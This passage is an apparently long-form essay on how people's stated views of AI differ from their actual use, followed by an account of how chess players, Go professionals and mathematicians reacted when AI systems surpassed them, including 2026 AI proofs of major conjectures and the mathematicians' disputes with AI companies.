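The first group was asked about preference, but the researchers treat their answers as predictions. Someone can prefer to do a task without AI and still use it when it is right there. The chatbot was also unusually easy to reach, and people may have thought the researchers expected them to try it. Some used it only to check an answer they already had, or out of curiosity. The same people would probably use AI less for tasks like adding 27 and 56 at home, where they would have to open an app first.

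Both groups came from the same population, so their averages should have been close if people knew what they would do. But the averages don't show how many people were wrong. Suppose 100 people each say whether they would use AI for a task and then do it, with 33 saying they would and 47 using it. If the 47 include all of the 33, then 14 people misjudged themselves. If the 47 include none of the 33, then 80 people did. Either case would produce the averages in the table. The researchers used separate groups because someone who has just said she would do a sum herself may feel obliged to do so.

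People with a more positive attitude to AI used it more. Participants rated four statements about AI from one to ten. If the published coefficient is on the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, each extra point on the average rating would raise a 50% chance of using AI to about 56%. But participants rated the statements after doing the tasks, so the tasks may have influenced their attitude. How much people enjoyed hard thinking made no measurable difference to their AI use.

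### What chat histories show

Chat histories let researchers compare what people say with what the same people did. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 52 Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Their histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. To protect their privacy, participants ran the histories through an online tool and gave the researchers only the resulting labels and totals.

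The study covers personal questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job. Someone can ask a chatbot for a verdict, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", or for help reaching her own, for example by asking what might make criticism fair or unfair. The researchers describe the first as using AI as an oracle. They defined four oracle roles for AI and four alternatives, and participants ranked the roles by how often they thought they had used them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the messages. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of the messages.

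Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they most often gave AI. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make or approve a decision third, but it was the most common role in their histories. Asking AI to lay out perspectives without judging between them was second in their ranking but second least common in their histories. Participants ranked an oracle role near the bottom or left it out in 49% of the cases where it was among their three most frequent, compared with 19% for the other roles.

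Participants could have made these mistakes without being dishonest. People may remember one long conversation about a career change better than 20 quick questions about what to text someone, but the quick questions can count for more in a tally of messages. Some may also have flattered themselves, because the study described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second sounds more admirable. Others may have understood the roles differently from how Gemini applied them. After seeing their results, 92% agreed that the report was accurate, but people often accept plausible descriptions of themselves, as readers of horoscopes do.

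Many participants were uncomfortable with what they saw. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Of the 52 participants, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and four said less. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would ask AI for fewer judgments and decisions. The labels may have caused some of this discomfort, since few people would like to see a chart of how often they had asked AI what to think. The researchers did not check whether anyone cut back. The participants were also unusual, since of the 932 people who began the screening survey, only 139 qualified and 52 finished the study.

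Cheng and colleagues also had 520 people discuss a real decision with an AI model, presenting it to some of them as another person. Those who knew it was an AI had described AI with a metaphor before the conversation. People whose metaphors were warmer were more likely to ask the model for a judgment or decision, with the odds rising by 55% for each standard deviation of warmth. Because the metaphors came first, the conversation can't have caused the attitude, but years of using chatbots could have shaped both the attitude and the requests.

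### Students and their classmates

Most surveys of AI use have no chat histories to check the answers against, so Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago asked students about their peers' use as well as their own. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), they report that about 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI, while about 90% said their peers did. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days.

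Asking students about their peers' AI use assumes that a student who is ashamed of using AI has no reason to hide that her friends use it. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* argues that the rate students report for themselves should match the rate they report for their peers, because every student is also someone's peer. Imas thinks the true rate is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on students' laptops in his classroom.

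For Imas to be right, many students must have given false answers. If 90% used AI and only 60% admitted it, then 30 of every 40 students who said they didn't use it had used it. Alternatively, students may overestimate how many of their classmates use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink or take drugs. AI use is also easier to notice than non-use, because students can see a chatbot on a laptop in the row ahead.

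The 30-point gap could have arisen without any student lying or misjudging the others. The Hechinger Report says that 90% of the students believed "the average student on campus" used AI, and Imas describes asking about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does use it, and all 338 could have said so truthfully. This doesn't explain the answers about frequency so easily. If the typical student uses AI four or five days a week, about half of the students should have reported using it at least that often. But the figure for students' own use is the most common answer, not the median, so the gap in frequency may be smaller than it looks.

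The researchers then asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. Most mentioned shame, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work. So students find this explanation believable, which is some evidence for it, since they know how their friends talk about AI. But they were explaining other people's survey answers, and one of them thought that a few heavy users had given everyone a false impression. Imas acknowledges that only records of what students do on their computers could settle the question.

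In surveys elsewhere, a larger share of students have said they use AI. In a Harvard survey described in The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives*, 87.5% said they used it. A more recent blog post, *Research paper: Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026*, describes a survey in which 84% said they used it at least once a week. Chicago's students may have used AI less, been more ashamed of it or understood the question differently.

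People seem more willing to admit to using AI when they are anonymous. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had cheated with AI. When the researchers invited 15 of them to an interview on the subject, only one accepted.

Some survey methods hide each person's answer even from the researcher. For example, students asked whether they use AI could each secretly toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show that a student uses AI. If 80% of the class says yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin. The other 30 come from the half of the class that answered truthfully, so about 60% of students use AI. Imas says that methods like this work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves.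 *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that the usual remedies can also confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

### The social cost of admitting it

Students who worry that using AI makes them look lazy have some reason to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

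The second experiment showed that this fear was justified. Participants read about employees who got help from AI, got help from another source or worked alone. They rated those who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. Dolan (2025) reports in *People who use AI may pay a social price* that the employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

In the third experiment, 1,718 participants acted as managers and chose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the person they hired had done a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. In the fourth experiment, participants rated AI users slightly more suitable than non-users when the job was clearly suited to AI, such as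 sending personalised emails.

People also think less of AI users when they can see the work or when the user is an expert. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who use AI for practical tasks, such as writing code, receive much less criticism than those who use it for social ones.

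These penalties explain why an employee might hide her AI use from her manager, but they explain less well the answers to an anonymous survey, which no manager will see. The penalties also depend on the workplace. Imas suggests that where employers push staff to use AI, people who avoid it may claim to use it more than they do.

If people who use AI judge other users less harshly, the penalty should shrink as AI use spreads. Imas expects the shame to fade, as it did with calculators. Fading shame would make survey trends harder to interpret, because a rise in reported use could come from more people using AI, more users admitting it, or both.

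### Favourable words and unfavourable associations

In *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022) report what looks like the opposite gap, in which people speak well of AI but react badly to it. They recruited 1,139 people online around New Year 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and gave them an implicit association test followed by a questionnaire. They excluded people who did not finish or seemed to answer carelessly, which left 829.

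In the test, participants used two keys to sort pictures and words as quickly as they could. The pictures showed humans and machines doing the same jobs, such as a delivery boy and a drone delivering pizza, and the words were either pleasant ("joyful") or unpleasant ("nasty"). In one round, people pressed the same key for AI and unpleasant words, and the other key for humans and pleasant words. In another round, AI shared a key with the pleasant words and humans with the unpleasant ones. Someone who associates AI with unpleasant things should be faster with the first arrangement. The score is

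d = (average time when AI is paired with pleasant words − average time when AI is paired with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the times in both rounds.

If someone takes 900 milliseconds on average when AI is paired with pleasant words and 750 when it is paired with unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 300, her score is 150/300, or 0.5. Fietta and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as unfavourable to AI and scores below −0.2 as favourable.

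| Measure | Favourable to AI | Neutral | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| Association test | 6% | 17% | 77% |

Just over half of the participants (439) stated a favourable opinion and had an unfavourable score. But the test compared AI with humans, while the question asked about AI alone, so someone who likes AI but prefers humans could give a favourable answer and still get an unfavourable score. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures should have matched more closely, and that all their pictures showed AI replacing people. One of the machines was a war drone, which many people would find unpleasant for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

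The sample was also unusual, since more than a quarter of participants said they worked in AI. Those participants had more favourable scores than the others, which suggests that the test measures something real, though it may be measuring familiarity with the technology more than a hidden opinion of it.

Psychologists also disagree about whether these tests predict behaviour. In 2009 Anthony Greenwald, the test's lead inventor, and his colleagues combined 122 reports on various subjects and found an average correlation of about .27 between people's scores and their behaviour or judgments. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked only at studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about .15. The scores therefore account for about 7% of the variation in behaviour on the first estimate and 2% on the second.

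Greenwald and his colleagues replied that small effects can matter when they influence many people or many decisions. Critics point out that people often get quite different scores when they retake the test. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies that tried to change people's implicit associations, and found no evidence that changing them changed behaviour.

A test with these weaknesses can still show an average difference between groups, but it is a poor way to tell whether a particular person secretly dislikes AI. Researchers could check whether it is useful here by giving people the test, asking their opinion of AI, and later letting them choose between advice from an AI and advice from a person. If the test scores and stated opinions together didn't predict those choices better than the stated opinions alone, there would be little reason to treat the scores as people's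 real attitudes.

### Whether use shows what people really think

The American investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, thinks people's behaviour is a better guide to their view of AI than polls. On The a16z Show, he said that polls show American voters "in a total panic" about AI, and contrasted this with their revealed preferences. Andreessen stands to profit if AI is popular, but his argument still deserves an answer.

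Using a chatbot every day takes time and perhaps a subscription fee, whereas giving a pollster a gloomy answer requires no sacrifice. People also follow many of a chatbot's wrong answers, and readers in one experiment offered about as much for the end of a story when they thought AI had written it as when they thought a person had. If people under-report their use, then even surveys that ask about use understate AI's popularity.

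But a choice only reveals a preference among the options a person has. If a commuter buys a car after her bus route closes, she evidently prefers driving to walking, but she may still wish the bus were running. Similarly, someone who opens a chatbot prefers using it for that task in a world where AI exists and her competitors have it too, but her choice doesn't show whether she prefers that world to one without AI.

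Her choice may also rest on habit or a mistake. The third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Because the assignment was random, the difference doesn't come from what people already thought of AI.

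People in the second study expected AI to save them about 56 seconds per task. It saved about 7.5 seconds on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and on easy tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. Using AI didn't correct the error. In the third study, people who had started with AI were less likely to agree that working alone would have been faster. The results show that people can keep choosing a tool for a benefit it isn't giving them, though these were tiny tasks with an older model, GPT-4o, and AI can save hours on larger ones.

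Others use AI because they feel they have to. Kale told the University of Chicago that students feel they need AI to keep up, while much of what they hear from professors and peers suggests that using it is bad. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student* (2026) concluded that many students who were unsure of the benefits of an AI study companion would still adopt one to avoid falling behind. One participant who shared chat records with Cheng and colleagues wanted to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" at work, though about half of the people in that study were content with how much they used AI.

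Research on social media shows that people can use a product they would prefer nobody used. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok accounts temporarily. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed on TikTok, but they would have paid $28 to have their fellow students deactivate too. Many of them used TikTok mainly because everyone else did, so their usage alone was poor evidence that they were glad to have it. Chatbots may be different, because a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't have one. An experiment that offered students or office workers the same two choices about AI would test Andreessen's claim much more directly than usage figures do.

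People who are glad to have AI may still want governments to restrict it, just as a driver can support speed limits because they also apply to everyone else. About half of the Americans who use AI every day say they are worried about it. Andreessen has a good reply to people who call AI useless and then use it all day. His reply is much weaker when someone finds AI useful for writing emails but fears what a more capable system could do, because using AI for emails is not evidence about whether companies should build a superintelligence.

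## What happened when experts were surpassed in chess, Go and mathematics

Chess champions, professional Go players and research mathematicians have built their lives on a single skill, so they have more to lose when a machine outperforms them than most people in experiments about AI do. Machines beat the best chess players in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016, and proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics in 2026. Many of these experts had said publicly what they expected, so we can compare their forecasts with how they reacted and what they did later.

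### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, was asked at a press conference in Paris in 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) before 2000. "No way," he answered, and he offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble against a computer. Later that year, the computer Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

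In 1996 Kasparov lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In May 1997 he lost a match to an improved version 3½–2½.

Kasparov at first suspected that a person had helped Deep Blue. In the second game, the computer passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that increased its control of the board, and he did not believe a computer would play like that. He compared the game to the "hand of God" goal that the footballer Diego Maradona scored with his fist, and asked IBM for the computer's records. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, though it later published the records. Kasparov's reasoning resembled that of people who love a picture and conclude that a human must have made it.

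Twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov wrote that he no longer thought Deep Blue had cheated, but he still accused IBM of betraying fair competition.

Kasparov started working with computers long before he withdrew the accusation. In 1998 he played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster, in which both players could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

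### Chess after Deep Blue

In 2006 a program running on an ordinary computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Professionals now prepare with such programs, called engines, and memorise long sequences of moves that the engines recommend. Some players complain that this makes openings stale and have turned to a version of chess that shuffles the starting position.

People still wanted to play chess after machines became far better at it. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. The pandemic and a popular television series brought in many of those users, so the figure doesn't show that engines made chess more popular.

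Players accept an engine's judgment of which move is best, but they ban engines from competition. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, is an exception. Its international federation allows engines, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

### Lee Sedol, Fan Hui and Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and it has far more possible positions than chess. Before playing the program AlphaGo in March 2016, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He had some evidence, because AlphaGo had played less well than he did in games from the previous October, which its maker, Google DeepMind, had published. But he underestimated how much it could improve in five months, and AlphaGo won 4–1. After losing the third game, Lee apologised and said that the defeat was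 his own and not humanity's.

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". AlphaGo may not have been the only reason, since he had also quarrelled with the association that runs professional Go in South Korea and had kept playing for more than three years after the match. But he gave a similar explanation in 2024, telling *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game.

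Fan Hui, the European champion, responded differently. He lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015, then joined the project as an adviser and helped the team look for weaknesses. According to *Wired*, practising against the program helped him rise from 633rd in the world to the 300s within months. When AlphaGo made a move against Lee that baffled the commentators, Fan called it beautiful and said it was not a human move. Sharing in AlphaGo's success probably made the program easier for him to admire, much as self-evaluation maintenance would predict. He had also never been the best player in the world, so he had less to lose than Lee.

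In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move the player chose and after the move the program preferred. If those chances were 52% and 55%, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's. They also recorded when a player first departed from every earlier game in the data.

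The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than before. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted professionals to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Some of the new moves may have been new only to humans, because a professional who copies a program's unusual opening appears in the data as an innovator. Copying would also raise a player's score automatically, since an AI did the scoring. This is a bigger problem for the idea that AI made players more creative than for the finding on quality, because these programs beat every human and the moves they choose are very probably better. Either way, professionals were changing how they played in games that affected their income and ranking, which is much stronger evidence that they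 accepted the machine's judgment than a survey answer would be.

### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians had about a year to watch AI improve, whereas chess players had decades. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least not a correct and good one (quoted in Willison, 2025). A journalist for Quanta Magazine (2026) began reporting on AI in mathematics at about that time and expected to find a few niche uses. By early 2026 he had concluded that fundamental change was coming.

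Some forecasts went out of date within weeks. An August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though they were producing results at the level of PhD researchers. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

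The most famous of those seven problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure. The next morning he woke to news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis.

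Experts have also changed their minds about what would impress them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium Prize Problems would be "the time to panic". He complains that people now treat whatever AI has just done as unsurprising and choose something else as the real test. But he is describing his colleagues from memory, and they may not be the people who are changing the test now.

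### First reactions

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of the problems, it supplied a proof certified by Lean, a program that checks each logical step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them.

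The blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in their immediate feelings for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "was complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems in his field on the list, and had expected this to happen about a year later. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and bewildered. In The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said of one proof that a human who found it would instantly win a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. None of these mathematicians thought less of a theorem because an AI had proved it, whereas readers tend to rate a story lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

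Distinctiveness threat should be strongest here, because AI had taken over a skill central to these people's self-image. Some responded by emphasising other parts of the job. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians also choose good conjectures and that the goal "must always be human understanding", though he was sad that solving problems would no longer set them apart. Wu noticed people in other fields claiming that the problems AI had solved there were not very important. Roman Sauer warned mathematicians against retreating to whatever still seems human in mathematics, because their role would keep shrinking. He wanted them to expand their idea of what a mathematician does. Sauer had found that OpenAI's proofs of two very different problems used one of his own techniques, which may have made the results easier for him to welcome.

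One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked on it for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him that night. She called the construction "some alien craziness" and said the paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. She then asked OpenAI's model Astra to explain part of it, which it did by combining claims from all over the paper. She also thought mathematics might become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check.

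Aaronson thought two things softened the blow for Moshkovitz. She had always believed the conjecture while many colleagues doubted it, and those colleagues were now in the same position as she was. He took similar comfort in November, when an OpenAI model settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident of a different answer, and he is glad in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) to have been right to doubt them. Both seem to have kept comparing themselves with other people, even after a machine had outperformed everyone.

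The shock also wore off quickly. In the same November post, Aaronson writes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, only a few days old, already felt like last week's news. Another researcher had just used AI to prove a result that would have been among the best in his field in 2025. Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened, and the use of AI no longer surprised anyone.

### Objections to the results

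Few of the prominent objections were that the theorems were false. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts that the proofs varied wildly in quality and would take months to check. Better writing would resolve his complaint, because it is about how hard the proofs are to read.

Before these results, a mathematician wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that they would never trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, and welcomed programs like Lean, which can do much of the verifying. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians cared about, and Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's release.

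By late November Aaronson was assuming that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he learned otherwise. He had better grounds for trust than the people who copied a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, because he knew that the companies had repeatedly backed up their results with Lean certificates. The people solving the puzzles had no comparable evidence about the chatbot. Aaronson also distinguished believing a proof from understanding it, and thought that understanding might take mathematicians years.

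In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians launched in September, rejects OpenAI's claim that the October release advanced mathematics and calls for a science "that centers human understanding". Its rejection is hard to defend if mathematics is a collection of true statements, because the collection grew a great deal in one day. It makes more sense if mathematics is what people understand, since nobody yet understood most of the proofs. Even on that view, the release gave mathematicians a great deal to learn from.

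### Objections to companies' conduct, credit and careers

Many mathematicians accepted the results but objected to how companies had produced and published them. In August, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reported complaints about ten earlier results. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) described questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished work on problems related to Navier–Stokes. The dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools for discoveries they haven't yet published. Researchers could have the same concern about a human rival with access to their notes.

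OpenAI also published little about its methods. Gary Marcus, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), complained that it had not disclosed its procedure, training or failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system would be equally good outside mathematics. Marcus is a psychologist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, but Wilton, a mathematician, also criticised OpenAI for withholding the failure rate. In November, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the lack of transparency was still causing problems.

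Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made a broader objection in September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they described a "severe misalignment" between the companies' goals and those of mathematics, and argued that mass-producing proofs endangers the human culture of the subject. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, but now wrote that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". His opinion of AI had become less favourable as its mathematics improved, but the reason he gave was the companies' conduct.

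The worry about careers would remain even if the companies behaved perfectly. Bradford feared that bright young people would have no reason to spend years learning a craft that machines had mastered. Wilton argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they provide structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. OpenAI could answer Marcus by publishing more about its methods, but it could answer Wilton only by leaving some problems alone or releasing solutions more slowly.

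Aaronson thinks the demand that companies leave the problems alone is untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, that a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have the same tools, and that its supporters have not shown how it would benefit anyone but mathematicians. The first two points are strong, but the third is weaker because Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. If people learn to understand difficult proofs by solving open problems, then the public has some interest in how young mathematicians learn. That interest would justify paying for their training, but not leaving a conjecture unproved.

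The mathematicians also disagreed about how far to cooperate. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, joined eight others in AGMAI, a group that advises on AI and mathematics. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), he stresses that the members are unpaid and independent of the AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics says the group had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models, but Aaronson says OpenAI released the October results on the group's recommendation. Both could be right if the group opposed the testing but preferred publication once the results existed.

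### Pledges and practice

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which was founded to protect mathematics from AI companies, asks its members to promise publicly that they will not work for these companies or publish AI-generated text. A third promise, to avoid AI in core mathematical work, is optional. *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that 654 of the association's 1,008 members had promised to do research without AI as of 21 October, so about a third had not.

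These are promises, and nobody has published records of whether people keep them. Because the promises are public, members may also sign to show support for colleagues, and those who later use AI will have a reason to hide it. Refusing to work for AI companies is easier to check, and people with job offers from those companies give up the most by refusing.

Some mathematicians object to the companies while still using AI. When Tao republished the association's October statement on his blog, he noted that the post had been converted from another file format using AI. This is consistent with his complaint, which was about a race between companies, and converting a file is not core mathematical work. Moshkovitz came closer to depending on AI, since she found the paper unreadable without the kind of system that had written it. Anyone who wanted to understand the new proofs quickly would find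 it hard to boycott AI.

Professional bodies have begun to adapt too. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* describes a declaration, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, that 16 researchers developed after a conference in Leiden and published in June 2026. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026), one of their five working groups dealt with open-source tools and another with collaboration between universities and AI companies.

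### Comparing the three professions

These cases show how some experts reacted, but not what most of their colleagues thought. Kasparov and Lee are famous partly because they lost to machines, and people remember their confident forecasts because the forecasts were wrong. The contributors to Proofs and Prompts volunteered within days of a shock, and people with mild feelings had less reason to write. Shin and colleagues' data are more representative because they include professionals who never gave an interview. The records show players learning from machines and playing better, whereas someone who knew only about Lee's retirement might think that AlphaGo had demoralised the profession.

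The experts have also had different amounts of time to react. Kasparov took twenty years to withdraw his accusation, while the mathematicians had known about the October results for only two months by early December. Anyone judging Kasparov's attitude to computers two months after his defeat would have missed the collaboration he began the following year.

Chess and Go also had an advantage that mathematics may lack, which is that spectators pay to see two people compete even though a phone could beat both. Each game is a new contest, but if a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, no mathematician can then be the first to prove it. Mathematicians could still compete at solving problems without machines, as teenagers do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but universities and governments mostly pay them to discover things and to teach.

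Research mathematics is more like correspondence chess than ordinary chess, because no referee can ban computers. It is unlikely to reach a similar deadlock, since people can always ask new questions. The harder problem is recognising good young mathematicians once a proof no longer shows that its author could have found it. Chess tournaments can still identify good players because the organisers don't allow phones inside.
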